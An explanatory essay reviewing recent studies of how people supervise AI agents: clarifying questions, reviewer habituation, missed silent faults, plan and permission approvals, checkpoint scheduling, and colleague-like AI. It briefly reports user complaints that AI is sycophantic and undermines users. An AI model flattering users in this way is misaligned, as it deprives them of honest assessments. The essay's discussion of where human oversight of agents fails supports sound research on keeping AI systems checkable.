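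An agent that asks a lot of questions isn't necessarily asking the right ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test from the company Scale AI, gives coding agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that they discover only as they work. It scores their questions with

- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real problem, and recall is the share of the real problems that it asks about. Suppose the clerk's invoices contain ten problems. An agent that asks five questions, four of them about real problems, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, and scores 0.53. One that asks 50 questions and covers all ten problems scores only 0.33, because 40 of its questions waste her time.

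Leading agents did badly on this test. Some were confident in a wrong belief and never detected that anything was missing. Others detected their uncertainty but still made the mistake, or asked broad questions that didn't help. Training one mid-sized model with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved its questions and results, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task, so the weakness may be fixable.

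*CONTRA* (2026) reports a similar problem in earlier methods. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions, while one that compared several versions of a program for disagreements asked many unnecessary ones. Its own method writes programs based on different possible answers to a question and checks whether the programs behave differently. By that test, the clerk's agent should ask whether a supplier is foreign, because the answer changes where it posts the £40.

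These questions may also affect what a supervisor learns from experience. If the agent asks sensible questions for months, the clerk may assume that it has no doubts when it doesn't ask. With a recall of 0.4, a clerk who assumed this would let six of the ten problems through.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub over seven months in 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests, or proposed code changes, from coding agents, and together they made 11,429 reviews. They approved 30.1 per cent of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the later half, while requests for revisions fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

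Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve more, or they may have got into the habit of approving code without inspecting it much. The researchers favour habit, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer can read code carefully and write few comments, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

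The study has evidence that reviewers weren't just becoming lenient. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. But the agents received updates during the year, and the study didn't measure whether their code improved. A statistical model linked the rise in approval of agents' changes to each person's experience more than to the date, but the two are hard to separate because everyone gains experience as the months pass. The study therefore shows that people approve more of the agents' changes as they gain experience, but it doesn't show that they miss more mistakes.

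### Six tasks with known faults

Dissanayake and colleagues knew where the faults were, so they could measure what people missed. Participants worked through two rounds of three tasks, and in each round the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent fault that the automatic checks missed, and one with a visible fault that they caught. A comment beside the failed checks explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults.

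The experiment used three measures of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how well people think they have checked. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. *Behavioural oversight* is the checking that can be observed, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running a test. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the fault.

Confidence was a poor guide to how well people supervised. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix a silent fault (79 per cent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager could learn something from a clerk who says she checked less carefully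 than usual, but little from comparing her rating with a colleague's.

People most often missed a fault that sensible checks can fail to catch. The agent's code had to combine overlapping class times in the same room. For example, a class from 9:00 to 10:30 and another from 10:00 to 11:00 should become a single block. If one class ended at 10:00 and the next began then, the code should have kept them separate. It combined those too, because the agent used "<=" (at or before) where it needed "<" (before).

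Suppose a participant sees that the automatic checks have passed and then tries two examples of her own. The program correctly combines two classes that overlap by half an hour, and it correctly keeps a morning class and an afternoon class apart. Both tests are relevant to the requirement, but neither can expose the fault. To find it, she has to try two classes that run back to back or notice the extra character in the code. Only one of the 12 people who faced this fault fixed it. The 12 spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task and rated their confidence at 4.08. The people who faced the refund fault, which most of them fixed, spent an average of 6.1 minutes.

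Participants improved in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed in a fuller test.

| Silent faults | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.09 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Recognised the fault | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the fault | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often as before, but recognised and fixed more faults. This is the experiment's best evidence that practice can help, though what they learned may have been specific to the laboratory. One participant said that failing a task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The clerk rarely gets this kind of feedback on the errors she misses. If a wrong posting goes unnoticed for a year, she will remember the month it was made as another success.

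### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

A visible failure might make people more watchful even if they get no report on their earlier work. When the silent fault came in the task immediately after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 (50 per cent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9 per cent). The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues allowed for task difficulty. They suggest that the failure made people check more effectively, but that the effect faded after a single success.

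There were only 11 cases, from six people, and if those people had fixed one more fault, the difference could plausibly have been due to chance. The researchers describe the result as suggestive.

The other 36 cases also make this result harder to explain. In those, the silent fault came before the visible one in its round, and people fixed 15 of the silent faults, or 42 per cent. The rate was only eight points higher when the previous task had failed. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, these six people should have returned to about 42 per cent, but they did far worse. Perhaps a correct result so soon after a failure convinced them that the agent was working properly again, or perhaps they would have done badly anyway.

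An office could use this effect cautiously, for example by checking the next few invoices after an obvious error. Relying on obvious errors to keep the clerk alert would be a poor plan, especially with a reliable agent, because the faults that matter most to her are the ones that are hard to notice. Attention can also decline within a session, as it appeared to in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

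### Skill in the work and familiarity with the agent

"Experience" can mean knowing the work, knowing the agent or having recently seen it fail, and these may not improve supervision equally. The clerk's years of handling supplier accounts help her recognise that a bank charge makes no sense for a local supplier. After a year with the agent, she may know that it often misreads American dates. Seeing it make an obvious error yesterday may make her more careful today.

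In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated themselves as more skilled in Python, the programming language used in the tasks, fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no clear difference.

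A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each session and rated how expert the user seemed at that task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which reconciliation rules a program had to follow and caught the unusual case it got wrong.

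Sessions by apparent novices ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices gave up on 19 per cent of these sessions without producing any code, while the other groups did so in 5 to 7 per cent. Working in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

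These results are better evidence that expertise helps people get work done than that it helps them catch faults. The rating of expertise depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people may have looked expert because the session went well. A session could count as a verified success if the tests passed or the user said the work was right. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed silent faults in code that passed its checks, and most of them were confident in the code, so many of those misses could have counted as successes by this standard.

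Knowing a particular project may also matter. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written pull requests that developers had accepted. Core developers engaged more deeply in reviews and suggested alternative solutions, while peripheral developers tended to accept changes even when checks were incomplete. Core developers may have understood the code better, or cared more because they would have to maintain it.

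Experience with an agent probably makes people better supervisors only if they learn about its mistakes. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that people learn this way. Of the developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66 per cent wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40 per cent of the others. But people can't learn from mistakes they don't notice, so after a year with an agent that makes few visible mistakes, the clerk may know how to word her requests and how long a reconciliation takes, but not where the agent's tables are likely to be wrong.

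### Planted errors over several months

To find out whether experience improves supervision, a company would have to plant errors in real work for months and count how many of them people catch. The team in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) kept much of the necessary record during three real experiments, logging who introduced, caught and fixed each error. The human caught 12 per cent of the AI agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third, often by looking at plots and judging whether the results made scientific sense. But such a log can include only the errors that somebody eventually noticed, while planting errors would also let a company count the ones nobody caught.

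Suppose 60 clerks each receive one planted error a week for six months. If they caught 50 per cent of the errors in the first two months and 40 per cent in the last two, the study would have more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting the decline, provided that the clerks changed at similar rates. The errors would have to appear in random order, because some are much harder to find than others. The company would also have to count the correct postings that each clerk rejected.

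A second group of clerks, chosen at random, should start using the agent in the fifth month. They would see the same version of the agent and the same errors as the experienced group, so an update couldn't explain a difference between the groups. This would avoid the main weakness of the GitHub study. Testing everyone's bookkeeping knowledge at the start would help separate the effect of skill in the work from the effect of familiarity with the agent. Varying the time between a visible failure and the next planted error would show how long people stay alert.

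The study should also test the effect of feedback separately. Half the experienced clerks could learn each week which planted errors they had missed, while the others learned only at the end. If both groups got worse at finding errors, even weekly feedback would not be enough to keep them looking. If only the clerks without weekly feedback got worse, the company would have good reason to tell supervisors what they miss. It would have to continue after the study, because supervisors seldom find out during ordinary work.

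## When in the work should a person be asked to judge?

Supervisors can catch more errors if the software shows them the work when an error is visible. Suppose the clerk asks her agent to build next year's budget from last year's ledger. The agent plans six steps: import the spending, class each cost as recurring or one-off, raise the recurring costs by 3 per cent, spread them over the year, total them by department and write a summary. At the second step it wrongly classes a £30,000 roof repair as recurring, which makes the budget £30,900 too high. The software could ask for her judgement at four points.

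| Point of judgement | What the clerk sees | Her chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Six sensible steps | She can mention the roof, but nothing on the screen is wrong yet |
| Each action | A request to fill in 400 cells | She would have to open the right row |
| A checkpoint after step 2 | The largest costs and their classes | She sees the roof among the recurring costs |
| The finished budget | A total that is too high | She may notice, but then has to find out why |

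Products often ask for a person's judgment at more than one of these points. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin pauses for approval of its plan and again when its code is ready for review. Some products accept only a yes or no, while others let the supervisor edit an action before approving it or approve it with a comment.

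### Plans and permission requests

Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. The company takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely than permission requests. There are at least three reasons why they might.

People are more likely to have preferences about a plan than about a single action. The clerk may turn down a sound plan because she wants the budget broken down by quarter instead of by month, but she probably has no view on whether the agent should open a file. A plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't. Plans come up less often, so people may pay more attention to each one, although Anthropic's testers did badly even before they had seen many prompts.

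The first reason matters most for supervision, because a rejection based on preference doesn't show whether people can find faults. Suppose ten of 100 plans contain an error. If users reject 35 sound plans because they wanted something else, and four of the faulty ones, they reject 39 per cent of all plans but miss six of the ten faulty ones. Anthropic doesn't report why people rejected plans or how many of the rejected plans were faulty.

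The two rates also apply to very different numbers of decisions. In a session with one plan and 50 permission requests, they would produce an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected actions, so people may step in more often over actions than over plans. The 3 per cent leaves out people who never saw the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request.

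Even when an action is clearly part of the task, whether to ask first can depend on the user's preference. Yan gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book an airport ride but may still want to approve the booking before it is made.

### People who helped with the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent better if they take part in the planning, the execution or both. The study assigned 248 online workers to four groups, and each worker did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent based on GPT-3.5. One group could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the agent's plan. Another group approved each action as it came, gave feedback or chose a different action. A third group took part in both stages, and the fourth left everything to the agent.

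Three of the original plans were good and three had flaws. The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

| Task | Original plan | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person checks actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
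| Return flight | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly. Editing the plan helped with the currency trades, where the plan had put two trades into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Editing made things worse with the alarms, where the plan needed no changes. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people could catch the mistake only during execution.

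He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other. All four groups scored about 50 per cent, the same as a person would score by trusting all six original plans. On the flawed plans, between 3 and 27 per cent of people in each group judged correctly. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." People who took part in planning were less confident in the plan, but their trust was no better calibrated.

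This measure is harsh in some cases. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent working alone completed the task 78 per cent of the time, so trusting the plan to give a correct result was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was top-rated, yet the task nearly always failed. The agent got the result wrong in 235 of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A person who judged every plan correctly would still have missed those failures.

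The Claude Code figures and this experiment are therefore more consistent than they seem. Participants were doing tasks for someone else, each with one correct outcome, so they had few preferences to assert, and they accepted plans that looked tidy. Programmers reviewing plans for their own software have many preferences. A newer agent would probably write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, but while the clerk could use one to ask for quarterly totals, she still couldn't tell from it how the agent would classify the roof.

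### How often should an agent stop?

Checking every action would eventually expose the roof, but it would interrupt the person hundreds of times. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat choosing when to check as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use real agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and inspected each step until they found the error, told the agent how to fix it, then waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

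The model based on these observations makes four assumptions. Work is clearly either right or wrong. The user doesn't know the task well enough to jump straight to the error. An error spoils every step after it. And once the user has verified a step, all the steps before it are right as well. The expected time to finish is then

- T(i, j) = C + P × B(j) + the sum over m of Q(m) × (D + F + R + B(m − 1))

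where

- T(i, j) = the time to finish if the user has verified step i and next checks after step j
- C = the time for that check
- P = the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right
- Q(m) = the chance that step m, somewhere between i + 1 and j, is the first wrong one
- D, F and R = the time to find the error, explain the fix and redo steps m to j
- B(x) = the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step x

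A computer solves this by starting at the last step, where a check is required, and working backwards. For each earlier step, it tries every possible next checkpoint and keeps the quickest one.

A simplified version of the budget shows when an extra check is worth making. Suppose a check takes the clerk two minutes, searching for an error takes her one minute a step, and the agent needs three minutes to redo a step. Only one step can go wrong, and the agent gets it right the second time. If she finds the roof error only at the end, she inspects two steps, waits for the agent to redo five and checks again, which takes 19 minutes. If she checks straight after step 2, dealing with the same error takes seven minutes. The extra check takes two minutes every time and saves 12 when there is an error, so it is worth making if the chance of an error at that step is more than one in six. A check straight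 after step 5 would save only three minutes when there is an error, so the chance of one would have to be more than two in three to justify the check.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once checking only at the end and once at the checkpoints the model chose. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5 per cent, and 39 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 per cent slower when it came late.

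All the trials in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed for the agent, about a third of such tasks would be error-free, and the extra checks would only add time to those. Participants also never tried a simple alternative, such as one check halfway. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than random checkpoints at the best average frequency. For tasks made of similar steps, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position.

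A bigger weakness is the model's assumption that a check always reveals whether the work is right. In the study of real agents, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 runs. If the clerk glances at the list after step 2 and overlooks the roof, the first two steps count as settled under the model. When the total later looks too high, she would search only the later steps, which don't contain the error. A checkpoint helps only if she can recognise the fault there, and many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could not recognise faults in far simpler work.

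The model also accounts only for time. In a 16-step task where each step is 99 per cent reliable, it schedules a single check at the end. One late check is sensible if an error takes a few minutes to fix, but not if step nine emails the budget to the bank. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Stopping where a mistake would matter

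A common way to decide when to ask a person is to sort actions by risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions, such as reading files, without asking. It tells the user about medium-risk ones, such as saving a draft email, and waits for approval before doing anything costly or irreversible. The clerk's agent could read the ledger without asking but would need approval before sending the budget to the directors.

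The guide adds that software could learn the tiers from behaviour, by no longer asking about things the user always approves. This would be a bad idea for someone who approves out of habit, because the software would then drop her remaining prompts. Claude Code, by contrast, goes back to asking the user if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

Sorting by risk would not catch the roof repair, though, because writing "recurring" in a cell is reversible and looks harmless. The agent needs a fact at that point, not permission. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests this distinction by having language models decide whether to act, ask for authorisation, request missing information or refuse. "May I replace last year's budget?" is a request for authorisation, and the clerk can answer it with one click. "Was the roof repair a one-off?" is a request for information, and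 she can't give that information through a yes-or-no prompt to approve writing 400 cells.

Sun and colleagues' method includes a stop of this second kind. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for ambiguities and asks the user a question only if an unresolved choice would affect the work. It reviews its results before reporting if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. Short questions may also suit people who are waiting for an agent. Pu and colleagues point out that most oversight tools assume users have the time and motivation to inspect the work properly, although the actual waits are brief and unpredictable.

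### A spreadsheet agent that pauses

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an AI agent add-in for Microsoft Excel that pauses for the user when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups the small operations in between, because people in an earlier trial found very fine steps tedious and very large ones hard to verify.

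At each pause, PISTA gives its reason and can show the formula, the cells it reads from and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can judge the formula instead of each cell. She can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison. Before it starts, PISTA also lists choices for the user to make, such as what to do with missing values.

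Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that had none of these features and only made its changes and summarised them.

| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per instruction | 13 | 28 |

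The richer explanations and shorter instructions are unlikely to be due to chance. Sabouri and colleagues report no statistical test for the number of issues, which includes some that the tool flagged. Twelve of the 16 participants said PISTA gave them a stronger sense of ownership of the result, and participants also felt more in control.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in the work, not just reviewing it afterwards. Their evidence supports this for understanding and ownership, but much less for catching errors. They did not plant errors, so nobody knows how many errors participants missed, and the finished spreadsheets were about equally good with PISTA and the ordinary agent. Some participants said they had caught things they would otherwise have overlooked, which is encouraging but hard to verify. The explanation score is also limited as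 evidence, because PISTA supplied formulas and reasons that people could repeat, while those with the ordinary agent mainly talked about its mistakes.

Taking part can also make people check less. One participant trusted PISTA more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". A clerk who has approved every step of a budget will know it better than one who sees only the finished version, but she may be slower to believe it is wrong. The study was too small, and its sessions too short, to show which effect is stronger.

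### Does a person improve the finished result?

Many teams now ask a person to judge the work only once it is finished. Anthropic says that engineers at Adobe receive finished code changes for review, and that research agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, work overnight and have their work ready for review by morning. Among Anthropic's business customers, users who rely on the automated check ship about 25 per cent more code changes, which gives reviewers more to judge.

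*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this kind of judgement. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

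| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

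On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, misreports this as worse outcomes "than either working alone", which the first row of the table contradicts. Vaccaro and colleagues use similar wording once in their own discussion.

Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments show the difference. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was to identify birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

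The gain in creating content could be due to chance, but it differs significantly from the loss in decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work leaves more room to divide the labour, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. Preparing a budget involves both deciding what counts as recurring and filling in the cells. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

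All these experiments predate most of today's agents, and few involved long chains of actions. They also compared average performance, so they don't show whether a person is worth including to catch rare but very serious errors, or to meet a legal requirement.

Results with agents so far are similarly mixed. In He and colleagues' experiment, adding people at both stages raised the share of correct results from 54 to 56 per cent, which could easily be chance. People helped most on the trip to Japan, where the agent was weak, and tended to make results worse on the alarms and the flight, where it was almost always right. But the trivia players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments did better than they would have by always picking the better agent, probably because they knew enough to tell when an answer fitted the question.

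If this pattern holds for office agents, we should compare the person's and the agent's strengths at each step, not for the job as a whole. The agent is probably better than the clerk at copying 400 costs and adding them up, so asking her to approve those actions would waste her time and might introduce mistakes. But she knows more about what happened to the roof. It is most useful to show her the dozen largest costs and ask for her judgment after the agent has classified the costs, but before it uses those classifications in later steps.

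## Does a colleague-like AI get challenged more or less?

Suppose the clerk's agent has a name, the company calls it her teammate, and after classifying the costs it writes, as a colleague might, "I've put the roof repair down as recurring. Does that look right?" She might be more willing to object, because people are used to discussing a colleague's work and the question invites an answer. But she might also be less willing, because correcting someone pleasant feels rude and the agent's fluent writing makes it seem competent.

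The example changes three things at once. The label is what people are told the AI is, such as a tool or a teammate. Human-likeness is how much the AI seems like a person, for instance because it has a name and chats. Conduct is what the AI does in the exchange, such as agreeing, disagreeing, asking questions or admitting mistakes. A company can change each one separately. It could call a plain spreadsheet add-in a teammate, or have a nameless tool ask the same question about the roof.

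Research on AI teammates often doesn't measure whether people challenge the AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), for example, reports field experiments on teamwork, productivity and performance, but a gain in any of these doesn't show whether anyone questioned the agent. To find that out, researchers would need the rates of overreliance and underreliance, which the experiments described below didn't measure. Those experiments are better evidence about what makes disagreement comfortable or awkward.

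### Teammates who might be AI

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 online participants into teams of three for a ten-minute text chat, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Teams ranked salvaged items by how useful they would be after a crash in a freezing wilderness, discussed an ethical dilemma, or did a creative writing task. Some agents were supportive, encouraging the others and building consensus, while others were contrarian and kept questioning and dissenting.

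Participants identified 31 per cent of the AI agents as AI, but they also mistook 28 per cent of their human teammates for AI, so they could hardly tell the two apart. In a short text chat, at least, an agent can seem so human that people would need a label to know it is an AI.

The table compares teams of two people and one AI with teams of three people. The differences are in standard deviations.

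| | One supportive AI | One contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | No clear change | −0.67 |
| Quality of the discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| Individual improvement on the survival ranking | No clear change | +0.85 |

People felt less safe speaking up when one of their teammates was a contrarian AI, and raters judged the discussion to be worse. In the survival task, the only one with an expert answer, everyone ranked the items alone before and after the chat. People with a contrarian AI teammate still moved further towards the experts' ranking than people in all-human teams did, so a less pleasant discussion may be more useful. But people who chatted with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human teams (by 0.62), so disagreement can't be the whole explanation. The survival exercise is well known, and the AIs may simply have had good answers already.

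The ratings of discussion quality may also partly reflect the AI's own messages, since raters scored transcripts of the group chats that presumably included them. The supportive agents wrote longer and more positive messages than people did, so they may have raised the score without making anyone else contribute more.

The contrarian agents were unpleasant as well as critical. They used more negative and moralising language than people did, and their tone was less positive. An agent could point out that a supplier is local without sounding annoyed. Yan and colleagues found that the agents' word choices accounted for part of the fall in discussion quality but little of the fall in teammates' psychological safety. This suggests that constant dissent can be uncomfortable in itself, though counting types of words is a crude way to measure manner.

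None of this shows how people treat an agent's mistakes. If the clerk feels less safe with a contrarian agent, she might keep her doubts to herself, or she might get annoyed and check everything it does.

### An objection from a machine

People received disagreement better in an experiment where everyone knew an AI was speaking. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three seniors and one junior. Each group discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors an ambitious one, and the seniors believed they were deciding whether the junior would get a bonus.

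Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. The AI posted after every eight messages, usually with a question that raised another option. The designers made its language persuasive rather than confrontational. In one version, the AI made only its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors couldn't tell which of its messages had come from the junior.

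Juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' average ratings | No AI | AI makes its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling of being marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI made only its own counterarguments, juniors felt about as safe as they did without AI and were more satisfied. One said that because the AI was also dissenting, "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group". So an AI can disagree without making people feel unsafe. Several things might explain why this one didn't have the effect of the contrarian agents in Yan and colleagues' experiment: it was gentler and spoke less often, people knew it was a machine, and juniors were already in a minority and may have been glad of an ally.

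Juniors felt less safe and more marginalised when they used the relay, which was meant to protect them. In interviews, several described watching the group dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Another said the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. A third welcomed its suggestion to consider another option. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how often seniors ignored the AI, so the interviews show only that some did. The differences in ratings are also uncertain because the 24 juniors were split between the two versions.

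This is one reason to think a plain "AI" label encourages challenge, because people who feel free to ignore an AI's objection may also feel free to reject its mistakes. But people who dismiss a message because a machine wrote it aren't judging whether it is right. If the clerk rejected more of her agent's postings just because a machine made them, her overreliance would fall but her underreliance would rise. And if she leaves it to the agent to tell her manager that the supplier accounts are a mess, he may find the message easier to ignore than if she told him herself.

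People's beliefs about who or what wrote a message can affect them even when the message is good. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who suspected that AI had written a message were less satisfied, even though communication had improved. None of these experiments compared "tool" with "teammate" while keeping the AI's words and behaviour the same, so they can't show what a company would gain or lose by renaming its agent.

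### A draft with no author

People may criticise an AI's work more freely because no colleague has to hear the criticism. Toshiki Otsuka and Yuki Murai describe this in *Reconfiguring Collaboration*, a paper in the conference volume *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025). They built Mizmi, a tool that sorts a group's notes into clusters and suggests what each cluster means. It typically leaves 30 to 40 per cent of the notes unsorted. They instructed it to sound like a detective thinking aloud, with phrases such as "seems to suggest".

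Two small groups tried the AI tool. One spent an hour and a half analysing the results of a workshop survey, and the other spent 11 hours planning a new project. Participants often found the tool's suggestions slightly off, which gave them something to correct. One participant said that people could join in without much conflict because the text was "not our own writing", and that nobody was committed to a right answer in advance. Another said that an AI's unexpected angle could throw a discussion off course unless the group had a firm idea of its own.

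This account of how an imperfect, tentative AI can make criticism easier is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Besides the interviewers, only five people took part. All five were men in their thirties and forties, and most had long experience of running group discussions. The interviewers operated the tool, and one group gave its interview a month afterwards. Nobody compared how freely people criticised Mizmi's drafts with how freely they criticised a colleague's.

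Two features of Mizmi may matter for the clerk's agent. Its suggestions were visibly incomplete, whereas her agent returns a table in which every account balances. Also, nobody thought of Mizmi as a colleague who had worked hard on a draft. If the company gives her agent a name and a cheerful personality, she may start to feel that criticizing its work means criticizing someone. That would remove the advantage these groups described, but no experiment here has tested this.

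The groups could criticise the AI freely, but their members still felt pressure to agree with one another. After the long session, one member wasn't sure whether he had said some things only because of the atmosphere in the room, and he wanted to go over the conclusions again alone or with his family. An office team reviewing an agent's budget together could have the same problem, even if nobody minds telling the agent it is wrong.

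### What workers say they want

Workers seem to want an AI that disagrees with them when it has reason to. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and drew a list of 75 qualities from the interviews. They surveyed 1,534 more people, of whom 732 rated some of these qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated them for an AI, using the same wording.

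One of the 75 was the opposite of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). An interviewee complained that AI agrees so readily that "You can have like a bad idea and think it's awesome". Another wanted it to question an instruction to delete a code repository, but not to refuse instructions without a reason. A third said it deferred to him when he was firm and undermined him when he was nice. These accounts describe two requirements that can conflict. The AI should tell its user when she is wrong, and it should then do what she decides unless there is a good reason to refuse.

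Respondents to the survey agreed more about candour than about warmth. Choudhuri and colleagues called a quality contested if clearly more than 10 per cent of respondents thought it unimportant or harmful in an AI. Seventeen qualities were contested, including friendliness, empathy and caring, but none of those grouped under integrity, such as avoiding sycophancy, stating uncertainty and showing reasoning. Respondents wanted seven of the 11 qualities concerning transparency and principle more strongly from an AI than from a human co-worker. Of the comments explaining why integrity mattered in an AI, 72 per cent gave defensive reasons, such as being able to assess its output and catch its errors.

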